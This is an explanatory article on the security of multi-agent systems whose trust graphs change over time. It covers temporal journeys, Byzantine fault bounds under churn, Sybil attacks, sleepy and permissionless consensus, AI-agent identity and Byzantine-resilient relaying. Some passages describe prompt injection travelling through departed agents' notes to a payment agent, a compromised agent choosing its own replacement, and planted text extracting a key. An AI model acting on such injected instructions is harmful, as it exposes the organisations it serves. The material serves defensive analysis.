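# Security of multi-agent systems whose trust relationships change over time

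## What a trust graph is and how it changes

A multi-agent system is a group of programs whose results depend on one another. Examples include copies of a database that vote on the order of transactions and sensors that pass readings from neighbour to neighbour. Developers now also build such systems from language models, where one program plans a task, several others do parts of it, and another checks the outcome. Each participant relies on some of the others by accepting their messages, acting on what they report, or letting them use rights it holds.

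Who relies on whom determines how far one malicious or hijacked participant can get. Most security results for these systems assume a fixed set of participants, fixed connections and a fixed maximum number of malicious members. Running systems often break all three assumptions, because participants join, leave and change their contacts. A graph that changes over time is the usual way to describe such systems.

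### Agents and edges

An agent is a separately addressable participant whose outputs can affect other participants, as defined in *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematisation of knowledge" covering 197 works on the security of systems built on language models. Two agents may run on the same language model, and a program that plans, criticises and verifies its own work behind a single address is one agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines agents more narrowly, as AI systems that make decisions independently and may hold private information. It also counts interaction through a shared environment, such as a file or a market, alongside direct messages. The broader *SoK* definition has the advantage of covering conventional software too, so classical and new results can share a vocabulary.

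The trust graph at time t is the directed graph G_t = (V_t, E_t), where V_t is the set of agents present and E_t the set of edges between them. An edge from X to Y means that something can pass from X to Y. There are three kinds:

- a message edge, if Y accepts messages from X
- a rights edge, if X has granted Y a right, for example to read a mailbox or to spend money
- a belief edge, if Y acts on X's reports without checking them for itself.

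One kind of edge can exist without the others. For example, a checker accepts messages from a worker because it does not believe them yet. In a rights edge, X passes a right to Y, but the reliance runs the other way because X now depends on Y not to misuse that right.

Casteigts, Flocchini and colleagues (2010), in *Time-Varying Graphs and Dynamic Networks*, label every edge, so that two agents can have several edges of different kinds, each available at its own times. A belief edge often also has a weight, such as a number between 0 and 1 for how much Y relies on X. Yang and colleagues similarly distinguish a system's communication topology, its membership and trust, and where authority is placed. They point out that a redesign usually changes several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which change made the system safer or less safe.

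### Four kinds of change

- Joining adds an agent to V_t, usually with a few first edges.
- Leaving removes an agent and its edges. Whatever other agents copied from it stays behind.
- Reconnecting keeps V_t as it is and adds or removes edges. Granting or withdrawing a right belongs here too.
- Changing a weight keeps both V_t and E_t as they are. If Y ignores every agent whose weight is below 0.5, though, a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 does the same as cutting the edge.

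These are worth distinguishing because different parts of a system usually carry them out. An attacker who wants to join must get past admission, but one already inside may only need to fool the router or the program that computes the weights.

In a closed dynamic system, only the edges and weights change. *The Shortest Temporal Exploration Problem* (2025) models a changing graph this way, as a sequence of graphs on a fixed set of nodes. In an open system, the node set V_t also changes, and churn is the rate at which agents join and leave. Casteigts and colleagues cover this case with a function that specifies when each node is present. They argue that changes in highly dynamic networks come too fast to model as faults and should be modeled as part of how the system works.

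"Open" has a second meaning in the literature on language-model agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for networks whose agents belong to different owners and share no identity provider, authorisation policy or audit mechanism. A single company that replaces one of its own agents at run time has an open system in the graph sense but not in this second sense, because one administrator controls everything.

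### Attackers and safety properties

A Byzantine agent may behave arbitrarily, including telling different lies to different agents. The fault bound f is the largest number of Byzantine agents that a result allows. For example, under the classical condition f < n/3, a group of n = 7 agents can tolerate two Byzantine ones.

Some attackers are not nodes of the graph. Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions: outside the system, at an authorised user interface, in control of one or more member agents, and in control of shared infrastructure such as the router or the shared data store. Only control of member agents corresponds to the Byzantine agent model. An outsider who plants text in an e-mail is not in V_t unless the analyst adds a node for the outside world, with an edge to every agent that reads from it. An attacker who controls the router can choose E_t. Schroeder de Witt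 and colleagues add that the attacker may be a coalition that grows during the run, as compromised agents attack others or persuade them to help. In that case, the number of Byzantine agents also changes with t.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as "no unauthorised agent ever obtains the right to pay". It concerns a whole run, and one bad run is enough to refute it. A condition on the graph at one moment is weaker, and the basic error in analysing changing systems is to mistake it for a safety property.

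### Why the order of edges matters

A snapshot is the trust graph at a single moment. In the strict sense used in *The Shortest Temporal Exploration Problem*, a path uses edges from only one snapshot. A journey may use edges from different moments. It is a chain of edges e_1, …, e_k with times t_1, …, t_k, such that e_i is available at t_i and t_{i+1} is no earlier than t_i plus the time it takes to cross e_i.

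In a system of three agents, suppose that X can reach Y only at time 1, Y can reach Z only at time 2, and crossing an edge takes negligible time. The two edges appear in different snapshots, so no snapshot contains a path from X to Z. But if Y stores what X sent and uses it in what it sends Z at time 2, X has influenced Z.

*Expressivity of Time-Varying Graphs and the Power of Waiting in Dynamic Networks* (2012) distinguishes direct journeys, which never pause on the way, from indirect ones, which do. The only journey from X to Z is indirect, so it depends on Y's memory. Influence can wait in many places in a language-model agent. Yang and colleagues list memories, summaries, plans, histories and other derived documents. They treat passage through stored state as a separate interface from messaging because it can bring influence back after the original exchange is over. Wiping Y's memory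 between the two times would cut the journey, but removing X would not.

If the times are swapped, Y can reach Z at time 1 and X can reach Y at time 2. Whatever X sends then reaches Y after Y's last contact with Z, so there is no journey from X to Z.

An analyst who checks the snapshots one by one finds no path from X to Z in either case and so misses the danger in the original order. An analyst who merges all edges into one graph, which the literature calls the underlying graph or footprint, finds the path X → Y → Z in both cases and raises a false alarm about the swapped order. Of the two errors, the false alarm is the safer one to make. Every journey consists of edges that the merged graph contains, so if the merged graph has no path from X to Z, no journey exists either. The price is that the merged graph of a long run may connect almost everyone to everyone, and a defender who acts on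 it will block a lot of harmless work. Merging also requires a list of all edges, including future ones, which nobody has for an open system. (If every edge keeps coming back and no agent forgets anything, the order stops mattering and the merged graph is accurate.)

Both errors can affect a whole network. *Finding Structure in Dynamic Networks* (2018) gives an example in which every node can reach every other over time although no snapshot is connected. Casteigts and colleagues give the opposite example, in which the underlying graph is connected but two nodes cannot reach each other. Journeys also differ from paths in other ways. *Characterizing Topological Assumptions of Distributed Algorithms in Dynamic Networks* (2011) notes that journeys are not symmetrical even where the edges are. If the links from X to Y and from Y to Z work in both directions, X still reaches Z in the original order,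 but Z still cannot reach X. Two journeys also cannot always be joined into a longer one. In the swapped order, X reaches Y and Y reaches Z, but X does not reach Z.

A simple record avoids both errors. For each agent v, keep a set I_t(v) of the agents whose influence may have reached v by the end of step t, and start with I_0(v) = {v}. At step t, add to v's set the previous set of every agent that has an edge to v:

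I_t(v) = I_{t−1}(v) ∪ ⋃ I_{t−1}(u), with the union over all u such that (u, v) is in E_t.

In the original order, Y's set contains X after step 1 and Z's set contains X after step 2. In the swapped order, Z's set never contains X. The method allows one edge per step and assumes, as a worst case, that every agent keeps and passes on everything it receives. It also needs a complete log of the edges, including those that run through shared files.

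A defender can use this record to enforce an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted change preserves. To keep X out of Z's set, the system refuses any edge from u to Z while u's set contains X. A rule that looks only at the current snapshot cannot do this, because in the original order the snapshot at time 2 contains no trace of X's message.

### A team of seven

A company that lets agents pay its suppliers might run a team of seven: a coordinator C, four workers W1 to W4, a checker K and a payment agent P, the only one allowed to spend money. W1 and W2 prepare payment requests from the company's own purchase orders. W3 and W4 answer e-mail from suppliers. K reads payment requests and sends the ones it approves to P, which trusts only K. The safety property the company wants is that no text from a supplier's e-mail ever reaches P.

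Then W4 leaves. A replacement, W5, joins because W3 refers it to the coordinator, and W3 passes on the notes it got from W4. Soon after, the coordinator moves W5 to payment requests and reconnects the checker to read W5's requests instead of W2's. The table lists the message edges that change. Throughout, the coordinator sends tasks to every worker present, and the edges from W1 to K, from K to C and from K to P stay in place.

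| Time | Agents present | Changing message edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, W1, W2, W3, W4, K, P | W4 → W3, W2 → K |
| 2 | C, W1, W2, W3, W5, K, P | W3 → W5, W2 → K |
| 3 and 4 | C, W1, W2, W3, W5, K, P | W5 → K |

No snapshot contains a path to P from a worker that answers e-mail, so a check of the snapshots finds nothing wrong. But a journey runs from W4 to W3 at time 1, to W5 at time 2, to the checker at time 3 and to P at time 4. An instruction hidden in an e-mail that W4 read can therefore reach the payment agent two steps after W4 has gone. Whether it has any effect depends on what W3, W5 and the checker do with it, which the graph does not show.

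The merged graph contains this route. It also contains W5 → K → C → W4, which looks like a leak of payment details to W4, although W4 had left before W5 joined.

The referral is a belief edge from W3 to C, and it gives an attacker another way into the system. If W4's notes persuaded W3 to recommend W5, W4 in effect chose its own replacement.

### What a fixed graph takes for granted

Fixed-graph analyses rest on four assumptions, and each supports a different kind of guarantee.

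- The set of agents is known. Guarantees about counting need this, for instance that each member has one vote and that a majority of votes comes from a majority of members.
- The edges are constant. This supports guarantees of confinement: an agent with no path to a secret or a right today will have none tomorrow, so one inspection covers the whole run.
- The fault bound is constant. Guarantees of agreement need this, such as the guarantee that honest members reach the same decision despite the Byzantine ones.
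- Connectivity does not depend on time. This supports guarantees of delivery, including those that count separate paths around malicious relays.

The small reshuffle in the team of seven affects all four. W5 was not on the original list, and the checker's edges changed. If W5 is Byzantine, the number of Byzantine agents has gone up even though the team still has seven members. W3 and W5 can exchange messages only at time 2.

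Designers of defences for language-model agents make similar assumptions, often without stating them. Yang and colleagues list conditions that such defences depend on, including authenticated identities, bounded membership, an honest majority or honest neighbours, stable topology and complete logs. They warn that changes in membership, routing, delegation or shared state can invalidate these conditions while the system runs. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues write that engineers designed older tools, such as encryption and access control, for fairly stable and well-defined identities. They add that most current deployments let agents reuse the credentials of a person or a service account, so once a few agents have delegated work to one another, it becomes difficult or impossible to tell which of them performed an action.

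### How current work describes the problem

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues base their research agenda on the claim that security in multi-agent systems is non-compositional, meaning that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. They attribute this to unequal information between agents, network effects that amplify small disturbances, new behaviour that arises when agents are combined, and shared state.

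In a 2024 experiment, Jones and colleagues paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one whose safeguards they had removed. Either model alone produced vulnerable code in under 3% of attempts, while the pair did so in 43%. The models are now old, and the weaker one was hardly safe. A person also divided up the work, so the experiment shows more about what an attacker can do with several agents than about what agents do by themselves.

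Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the claim to a minimal case. One agent has capability u1, another has u2, and a forbidden capability becomes available only when the two are combined, so agents that are safe alone are unsafe together. In the company example, one agent may add suppliers to the register and another may approve payments to any registered supplier, so together they can pay a supplier that does not exist.

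An ordinary graph of capabilities cannot show that obtaining one capability requires a combination of others. Each edge means that one capability is enough to obtain another, so any capability that two agents can reach together is one that at least one of them could reach alone. Spera therefore uses hypergraphs, in which an edge can start from several nodes and works only when all of them are present. Like an ordinary capability graph, G_t cannot represent such combinations directly. Its journeys trace influence from agent to agent, but they do not show a danger that arises only when one agent holds two rights, unless the analyst adds a node for the combination.

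Spera, who works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. Of 900 recorded tool-using runs from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This figure measures how common such steps are, not how often they lead to harm. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use the theory of computation to reach the same conclusion, that agents that are provably safe alone can still behave unsafely as a group.

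Composition can fail, but experiments are needed to determine how often it does in practice. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems and found the experiments inadequate. In 21 of the works, the question was whether a weakness of single agents persists or gets worse in a group, but only six of those 21 included the single-agent comparison needed to answer it. They also caution that interaction does not always make a system less secure.

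Their own account traces an attack from where it enters a system to the harm it does. They describe a system's setup along eight dimensions, one of which combines membership and trust. They treat membership as part of the system's security state, so the list of members needs the same protection as a password or a permission. Where agents can enter freely or create further agents, the malicious fraction can change during a run, so a claim such as "safe if fewer than a third are malicious" is incomplete until the designer specifies how admission, identity, spawning and revocation determine who counts as a participant. Yet 42 of the 44 evaluations keep membership fixed, and the other two allow limited spawning under one administrator. Only 18 report the exact number of agents, which readers need to work out the malicious fraction. Most of the evaluations begin after the agents have been admitted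 and their relationships set up, so they offer little evidence about how a stranger gets in.

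## Who may join, and how many of them may be malicious

Many agreement protocols rely on the classical condition f < n/3, or equivalently n ≥ 3f + 1, where n is the number of members and f is the number that may be malicious. Whether this condition holds depends on who is admitted. An agent that can bring in new members, or return as a new member after misbehaving, can break it without compromising anyone.

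### How joining and leaving change the bound

A group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine members. If it has two and an honest member leaves, the remaining six still include two Byzantine members but can tolerate only one.

The resulting failure depends on whether the protocol adjusts its thresholds. With seven members, it needs five matching votes for a decision. If it still needs five after an honest member leaves, the two Byzantine members can block every decision by staying silent, because only four honest members remain. If it recalculates for six members and one fault, four votes are enough. The Byzantine members can then vote for both of two conflicting proposals. If the honest members split evenly, each proposal gets four votes and the group makes two contradictory decisions.

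Growth can do more damage. Suppose one of the two Byzantine agents in the original group of seven is allowed to spawn members freely, and it adds three more Byzantine agents. The group now has ten members, five of them Byzantine, but a group of ten can tolerate only three.

In both cases, the condition holds as long as the margin m = n − 1 − 3b is not negative, where b is the number of Byzantine members actually present.

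| Event | Change in m |
|---|---|
| An honest agent joins | +1 |
| An honest agent leaves | −1 |
| A Byzantine agent joins | −2 |
| A Byzantine agent leaves | +2 |
| An honest member becomes Byzantine | −3 |
| A Byzantine agent replaces an honest one | −3 |

A group of seven with two Byzantine members has a margin of zero, so it cannot tolerate the departure of even one honest member. With one Byzantine member, the margin is three, and the group can absorb one spawned Byzantine agent but not two. Replacing an honest member with a Byzantine one leaves n unchanged but does as much harm as corrupting an honest member.

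In practice nobody knows b, and a designer can limit it only through rules on who may join. Yang and colleagues point out that these rules must also specify how much trust spawned or short-lived agents inherit.

### Why one attacker can count as many

In a Sybil attack, one attacker takes part under many identities. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) examined whether a system can prevent this without a central authority. He distinguished entities, the actual participants, from the identities they present, such as public keys.

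His model favors the defender by assuming that every message from an honest entity reaches all the others within a limited time, that encryption works, and that nobody can flood the network. It excludes direct cables between participants, because knowing which cable a message came through would already be a form of centrally supplied identification.

An agent has three possible ways to judge whether two identities belong to different entities. It can ask a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for them.

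A direct test has to demand something that one entity could not do alone, such as solving several computing puzzles at once. Douceur proves two limits on such tests:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ identities, because the test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass.
- If the tests do not all happen at the same time, the attacker can pass as any number of identities. It solves the puzzle for one identity and then uses the same machine for the next.

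Storage is a partial exception to the second limit. The tester can give each identity a large amount of data to store and keep asking for new excerpts. But this works only if the data fills most of a participant's storage, which leaves little room for useful work.

Vouching has limits of its own. Suppose that a newcomer needs q accepted identities to vouch for it:

- A group of q Byzantine entities can vouch for as many false identities as it likes. A smaller group can do the same if its combined resources equal those of q weakest participants plus one for each of its own members, since it can first pass enough tests to obtain q identities.
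- If honest members do not coordinate when they test newcomers, even an attacker with minimal resources can show a different identity to each set of q honest members. With 12 honest members and q = 3, it obtains four identities.

In the team of seven, the coordinator admitted W5 on W3's word alone, so q was 1. If W3 is compromised, it can bring in any number of agents this way.

False identities reduce the fraction of faulty entities a system can tolerate. If each faulty entity obtains g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities. When g = 4, a bound of one third becomes one twelfth.

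Without a central authority, a system can prevent one participant from posing as many only if participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers exceeds the number of faulty entities in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large peer-to-peer networks, but a small group of similar machines might meet them. A company that runs all its own agents has a central authority, so the argument applies to it only once it lets in agents from outside.

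An authority that hands out identities to anyone who asks is not enough. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority must give each entity exactly one identity, which in practice requires a manual or in-person check. It must also find and revoke lost or stolen identities. Douceur notes that some systems rely on an authority implicitly. For example, a system that identifies machines by network address relies on whoever allocates the addresses, and can lose its protection if they change how they allocate them.

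### Leaving and returning under a new name

An agent that can freely create new names can cheat, leave and return as a stranger, so blocking its old name achieves nothing. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes how much a community loses as a result.

In their model, players meet in random pairs in each round. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2, and the partner gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players, so α measures churn. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an existing player with a new name. Players also make mistakes with a small probability ε.

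With permanent names, the players can cooperate almost all the time by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round, and the average payoff is then at least 1 − 2ε. With free names, this rule fails because a cheat can return under another name. The players could deter cheats by agreeing that one act of cheating ends cooperation for everyone, but a single mistake or malicious player would then end it.

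Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers pay their dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them just often enough that nobody gains by cheating and starting again. In a large population with few mistakes, the average payoff is then about 1 − α/(2 − α). They prove that, for α below 0.3, no other equilibrium does noticeably better. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.)

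If 10% of players leave in each round, established players cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the community loses about 5% of the payoff it could have had. At 20% churn, the loss is about 11%. Players share this loss unequally. At 10% churn, an honest newcomer can expect a payoff of about −0.05 in its first round, while an established player can expect about 1.06.

A community could charge an entry fee instead. The money is not lost if it goes to other players, but a fee high enough to deter the richest cheats may keep out honest players who are poor or plan to stay only briefly. Agents that exist for a single task are especially affected, since they have no later rounds in which to earn the fee back.

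A trusted intermediary can instead certify one name per person in each community. With a blind signature, it can sign the name without seeing it, so the person stays anonymous. This scheme makes near-complete cooperation possible again and spares honest newcomers the dues. But the intermediary must recognise each person, which makes it the kind of central authority that Douceur argues is needed.

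The dues needed to deter cheating depend on what a cheat can gain, which in this model is one unit per meeting. An agent that can empty a company's bank account in one step has much more to gain, and dues that deter petty cheating would not stop it. High-value rights therefore need separate protection, however well the newcomer has behaved.

### Fixed members who come and go

Even if the list of members is fixed, the number of members running can change. *The Sleepy Model of Consensus* (Pass and Shi, 2016) calls a member awake when it takes part and asleep when it does not. In this model, everyone knows the full list and the members' public keys, and messages arrive within a known time, but nobody knows how many members are awake.

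A classical protocol that waits for votes from two thirds of all listed members stalls when half of them are asleep, even if none is malicious. Pass and Shi prove that members can keep a consistent, growing log of decisions as long as most awake members are honest at every moment. Their protocol uses Bitcoin's rule of extending the longest chain of records, but replaces the computing work with a lottery among the listed members. It also needs standard cryptographic assumptions and a shared random string.

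If the set of awake members can change arbitrarily, no protocol can give this guarantee unless a majority of the awake members are honest. A member that wakes after a long sleep may see two histories, one real and one made up by the attackers, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. In a group of seven with two Byzantine members awake, at most two of the five honest members can therefore be asleep at the same time.

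Attackers may also come and go, which is harder to handle, so some models restrict this. *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (2025), for example, assumes that corrupt members stay awake from the first round to the last. The usual reason for such restrictions is that an attacker who takes over a member gets its signing key and can keep using it. *Fully Fluctuating Sleepy Consensus from Minimal Assumptions* (Nieto, Efron and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier protocols therefore required the awake honest members to outnumber all members corrupted since the start, a total that can only grow over a long run.

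*Fully-Fluctuating Participation in Sleepy Consensus* (Efron and colleagues, 2025) assumes instead that the attacker controls what a corrupt member does but never obtains its key. A corrupt member that is asleep cannot sign anything, although it may have signed messages in advance. To detect such messages, the protocol uses functions that take a set time to compute. This works only if the attacker's hardware is not much faster than everyone else's.

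Nieto and colleagues remove the hardware assumption. Each member sends the others a fresh random number, and whoever returns it signed must be awake, because nobody could have signed it earlier. The signature convinces only the member that chose the number, because other members cannot know whether the number was fresh. Members therefore also pass on one another's numbers to be signed. From the signatures, each member learns who is awake and whose messages the others will accept if it forwards them.

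Their condition must hold in every round t:

|H(t − T_r, t + T_s)| > ρ · |A(t, t + T_s)|

H is the set of members that are honest and awake in every round of its interval. A is the set of members that are corrupt and awake in at least one round of its own interval. T_r is the number of rounds an honest member needs to recover after waking, and T_s is how long it must then stay awake to count. Setting ρ = 1 means an honest majority.

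This condition is stricter than requiring an honest majority in every round. Suppose that five members are honest, two are corrupt and always awake, and three of the honest members each miss a different round of the interval. At least four honest members are awake in every round, compared with two corrupt ones. But only two honest members are awake for the whole interval, which is no more than the number of corrupt members, so the condition fails.

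Nieto and colleagues also let corrupt members become honest again after a reset that wipes their state. They prove that agreement is possible under these conditions and leave speed and message complexity to later work. The list of eligible members is still fixed.

Whether the assumption about keys suits language-model agents depends on where the keys are kept. An attacker who hijacks an agent with planted text does not necessarily get the agent's key if a separate service does the signing. But if the agent can read the key, the attacker can try to persuade the agent to reveal it.

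### Doing without a fixed list

*Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) studies protocols that have no fixed list of members. It separates three difficulties: the set of possible participants is unknown, participants can stop at any time, and each participant can use any number of identities.

The last of these is enough to make agreement impossible. Suppose that agents must agree on 0 or 1 and that, if they all start with the same value, the honest ones must choose it. A Byzantine agent p0 can imitate a whole crowd of honest agents. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden compare three runs:

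1. All agents start with 0, but p0 imitates a crowd that starts with 1. The honest agents must choose 0.
2. An honest agent p1 starts with 0 and all other agents start with 1. p0 imitates a crowd that makes everything look to p1 as it did in run 1. So p1 chooses 0, and the other honest agents must agree with it.
3. All agents start with 1, but p1 is now Byzantine too and behaves as it did in run 2. The honest agents must choose 1. Yet everything looks to them as it did in run 2, where they chose 0.

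This contradiction rules out every protocol for any Byzantine fraction above zero, even if messages arrive on time, the set of participants is known and everyone is always active. The solution is to tie influence to a scarce resource, such as computing power or stake (money that a participant locks up as a deposit). The fault bound then applies to shares of the resource, so an attacker gains no influence by splitting one deposit among a thousand identities.

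With such a resource in place, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden define four settings. Some results in the table assume prompt messages, which arrive within a known time limit. Others allow late messages, for which the limit applies only after some unknown moment.

| Setting and example | Who is active | What is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless (Bitcoin) | Anyone, and the protocol has no information about them | Even with prompt messages, every deterministic protocol has a run that never ends if the Byzantine share is above zero. Randomised protocols work below one half |
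| Dynamically available (Ouroboros) | Some of the identities on a changing list | With late messages, no protocol reaches agreement with high probability, even without Byzantine agents. With prompt messages, randomised protocols work below one half |
| Quasi-permissionless (Algorand) | All honest identities on a changing list | Even with late messages, a deterministic protocol works if Byzantine agents always hold less than one third of the stake |
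| Permissioned (Tendermint) | All honest identities on a list fixed in advance | With late messages, the classical condition f < n/3 applies |

The dynamically available setting, as defined in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024), assumes only that if any honest agents hold stake, at least one of them is active. An agent that hears nothing from the others then cannot tell whether they have stopped or their messages are late. It may wait forever if they have stopped, but if it decides alone and their messages are only late, they may have decided differently. The quasi-permissionless setting avoids this problem because honest agents with stake never stop.

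The one-third condition in the quasi-permissionless setting is hard to check in advance because who holds stake depends on which transactions the protocol confirms. Those transactions can depend on network delays and on what the attackers do.

Former members are a danger too. An attacker may acquire old keys from participants who have withdrawn their stake and no longer care how the keys are used, then produce an alternative history that looks valid. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that every stake-based protocol in this setting is open to such an attack if its cryptographic tools are quick to use and give the same result at any time. Keys that expire can prevent the attack.

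### Identity and admission for AI agents

In the open networks that Zhu and colleagues describe, agents may advertise abilities that nobody can verify beforehand. A proof of identity can show that two messages come from the same agent or that a certain company runs an agent. But a fault bound also requires knowing whether two agents have different owners.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents from different suppliers exchange tasks. Each agent has an Agent Card, a file that gives its name, web address, skills and accepted login methods. Version 0.3, from July 2025, added optional signatures. A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but the same holder can sign many cards.

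Registries help agents find one another, but A2A does not define a standard interface for them, and each operator sets its own admission rules. Zhu and colleagues also discuss decentralised identifiers, which an owner can create without asking a central authority. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardised them in 2022 and explicitly allows an owner to have as many as it needs. This helps privacy but does not limit Sybil identities.

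In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on how to identify AI agents, authorise them and log what they do. These measures make it easier to hold someone responsible for an agent, but they do not limit how many agents an owner can run.

| Mechanism | Does it establish identity? | Does it limit the number of identities? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Yes, if the reader trusts the key | No |
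| Decentralised identifier | It shows control of the identifier, but not who the owner is | No |
| Credential from an issuer | Yes, if the issuer checks the owner | Only if the issuer allows one per owner |
| Registry | Only as well as the operator checks | Only if the operator sets a cap per owner |
| Fee for each identity | No | It makes them more expensive, without a fixed limit |
| Influence in proportion to stake | No | No, but extra identities bring no extra influence |

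Spawned agents make admission harder, because a parent may be able to give each child a valid identity. The designer has to decide what the child inherits. If every child gets its own vote, two Byzantine agents in a group of seven can become five in a group of ten by spawning three children. If a parent and its children share one vote, the group still counts as seven members with two Byzantine, which the protocol tolerates.

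Reputation raises a similar problem. A child that inherits its parent's good record avoids the dues that newcomers pay. If the child's misconduct never counts against the parent, the parent can cheat through one disposable child after another. A safer rule is to charge the child's misconduct to the parent's record as well. (Access rights need rules of their own, since a child may need only a few of its parent's.)

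A system can also give each owner one vote, shared by all the agents that owner starts. It then has to check that the owners are distinct, which is slow but happens less often than checking every new agent. One vote per owner still does not make the agents independent. Yang and colleagues note that agents that share a model, prompt or source of evidence can behave in correlated ways. If seven owners each run an agent on the same model, one piece of planted text might hijack all seven.

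## Relaying messages through a changing network

Even a limited number of malicious members can interfere with messages that have to pass through them. Many agents can reach one another only through relays, and a Byzantine relay can drop, alter or invent messages.

Suppose an honest agent p wants to send a message to an honest agent q, and at most f of the other agents are Byzantine. Relaying is reliable if q accepts a message as coming from p only when p sent it, and q eventually accepts every message that p sends.

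### Relaying in a fixed network

In *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, Dolev (1981) worked out when this is possible in an unchanging network whose agents do not sign messages. Each agent can tell which neighbour handed it a message, but has only the relays' reports of where the message was before that.

A network's connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal splits the network. With up to f Byzantine agents, the network can relay messages reliably between all pairs of agents if and only if its connectivity is at least 2f + 1. To tolerate one Byzantine agent, for example, the network must stay connected after the loss of any two agents.

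Dolev's method sends 2f + 1 copies of the message along routes that have no relay in common. Before passing on a copy, each relay adds the name of the neighbour that sent it. If relays added their own names instead, a Byzantine relay could leave its name out. The receiver accepts a message once it has f + 1 matching copies whose routes have no relay in common.

Byzantine relays can spoil at most f of the 2f + 1 copies, so at least f + 1 correct copies arrive. They also cannot get a forgery accepted, because every copy they tamper with carries the name of at least one of them, which means at most f forged copies can have separate routes.

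The receiver has to look for f + 1 separate routes, no matter how many copies arrive. If nobody knows the layout of the network, the agents can send copies along every possible route, but Dolev notes that most of the copies that arrive may then be false. Agreement on a value is harder because the sender may be Byzantine too, and Dolev (1982) proves in *The Byzantine generals strike again* that it also requires f < n/3.

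Menger's theorem (1927) relates connectivity, which measures how many agents an attacker needs to control, to the number of separate routes, which the method depends on. If p and q are not neighbours in a fixed graph, the largest number of paths between them that share no relays equals the smallest number of relays whose removal separates them. A designer can therefore count whichever is easier.

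### Why Menger's theorem fails for journeys

In a changing network, messages travel along journeys, which are paths whose edges must be available in the right order. *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Maurer, Tixeuil and Defago, 2018) uses a network with three relays and two time steps to show that Menger's theorem no longer holds. The example has the following edges, and a message can cross several of them within one step.

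| Time | Available edges |
|---|---|
| 1 | p → a, a → c, c → q |
| 2 | p → c, c → b, a → b, b → q |

A message can travel from p to q in three main ways:

- p → a → c → q, entirely at time 1
- p → c → b → q, entirely at time 2
- p → a → b → q, waiting at a between the two steps.

(A longer journey, p → a → c → b → q, passes through all three relays and does not affect the argument.)

The three journeys use the relays {a, c}, {c, b} and {a, b}. Removing any one relay leaves one journey intact, so an attacker has to remove two. Any two journeys share a relay, so the maximum number of journeys with no relays in common is one. In a fixed graph, this maximum would equal the number of relays the attacker has to remove.

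The merged graph, which contains the edges of both steps, has two separate paths from p to q, one through c and one through a and b. But no message can use p → c → q, because c loses contact with q before it hears from p. Because merging can add paths that no message can follow, it is safe when the aim is to confine influence but dangerous when the aim is to deliver messages.

The failure occurs even if a message can cross only one edge per step, because the same journeys exist when the edges appear over six steps: p → a, then a → c, c → q, p → c, a → b together with c → b, and b → q.

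The gap between the two numbers can also be much larger. *An Introduction to Temporal Graphs* (Michail, 2015) describes a construction by Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar that has 2k − 1 relays, for any k. Every journey uses at least k of them, so any two journeys share a relay. Yet any k relays are enough for a journey, so an attacker must remove k relays to separate sender and receiver. With five relays, for example, the attacker must remove three.

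*Temporal Network Optimization Subject to Connectivity Constraints* (Mertzios, Michail and Spirakis, 2015) proves a version of the theorem that holds for changing networks by counting departures. A departure is a pair of an agent and a moment, and blocking it removes every edge that leaves the agent at that moment. The largest number of journeys that share no departure equals the smallest number of departures an attacker must block to stop every journey.

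This does not help against Byzantine agents, which can misbehave at every moment. In the three-relay example, the routes p → a → c → q and p → c → b → q share no departure, but a Byzantine c can tamper with messages on both.

### The dynamic minimum cut

Maurer and colleagues instead count directly how many agents an attacker needs. Let Dyn(p, q) be the collection of relay sets, one for each journey from p to q. The dynamic minimum cut is the size of the smallest set C that contains at least one relay from every journey:

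DynMinCut(p, q) = min { |C| : C ∩ S ≠ ∅ for every S in Dyn(p, q) }.

In the example, the cut is 2. If p and q ever meet directly, no set of relays can separate them, and the cut is infinite.

Maurer and colleagues prove that reliable relaying from p to q is possible without signatures if and only if DynMinCut(p, q) > 2f. With signatures, the condition is DynMinCut(p, q) > f. (The introduction to their paper states both inequalities the wrong way round, but the theorems have them right.)

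Their algorithm for unsigned messages works as follows:

1. Each agent keeps a store of records. A record (s, m, S) means that message m, supposedly from s, has passed through the agents in S. At the start, an agent's store contains only its own message, with an empty set S.
2. Whenever an agent's store or its set of neighbours changes, it sends the whole store to all its current neighbours.
3. An agent that receives a record from a neighbour v adds v to S and stores the result, unless S already contains v.
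4. An agent accepts m from s when it has records of m whose relay sets no f agents could cut. In other words, for any f agents, at least one of the records has passed through none of them. The source s does not count as a relay.

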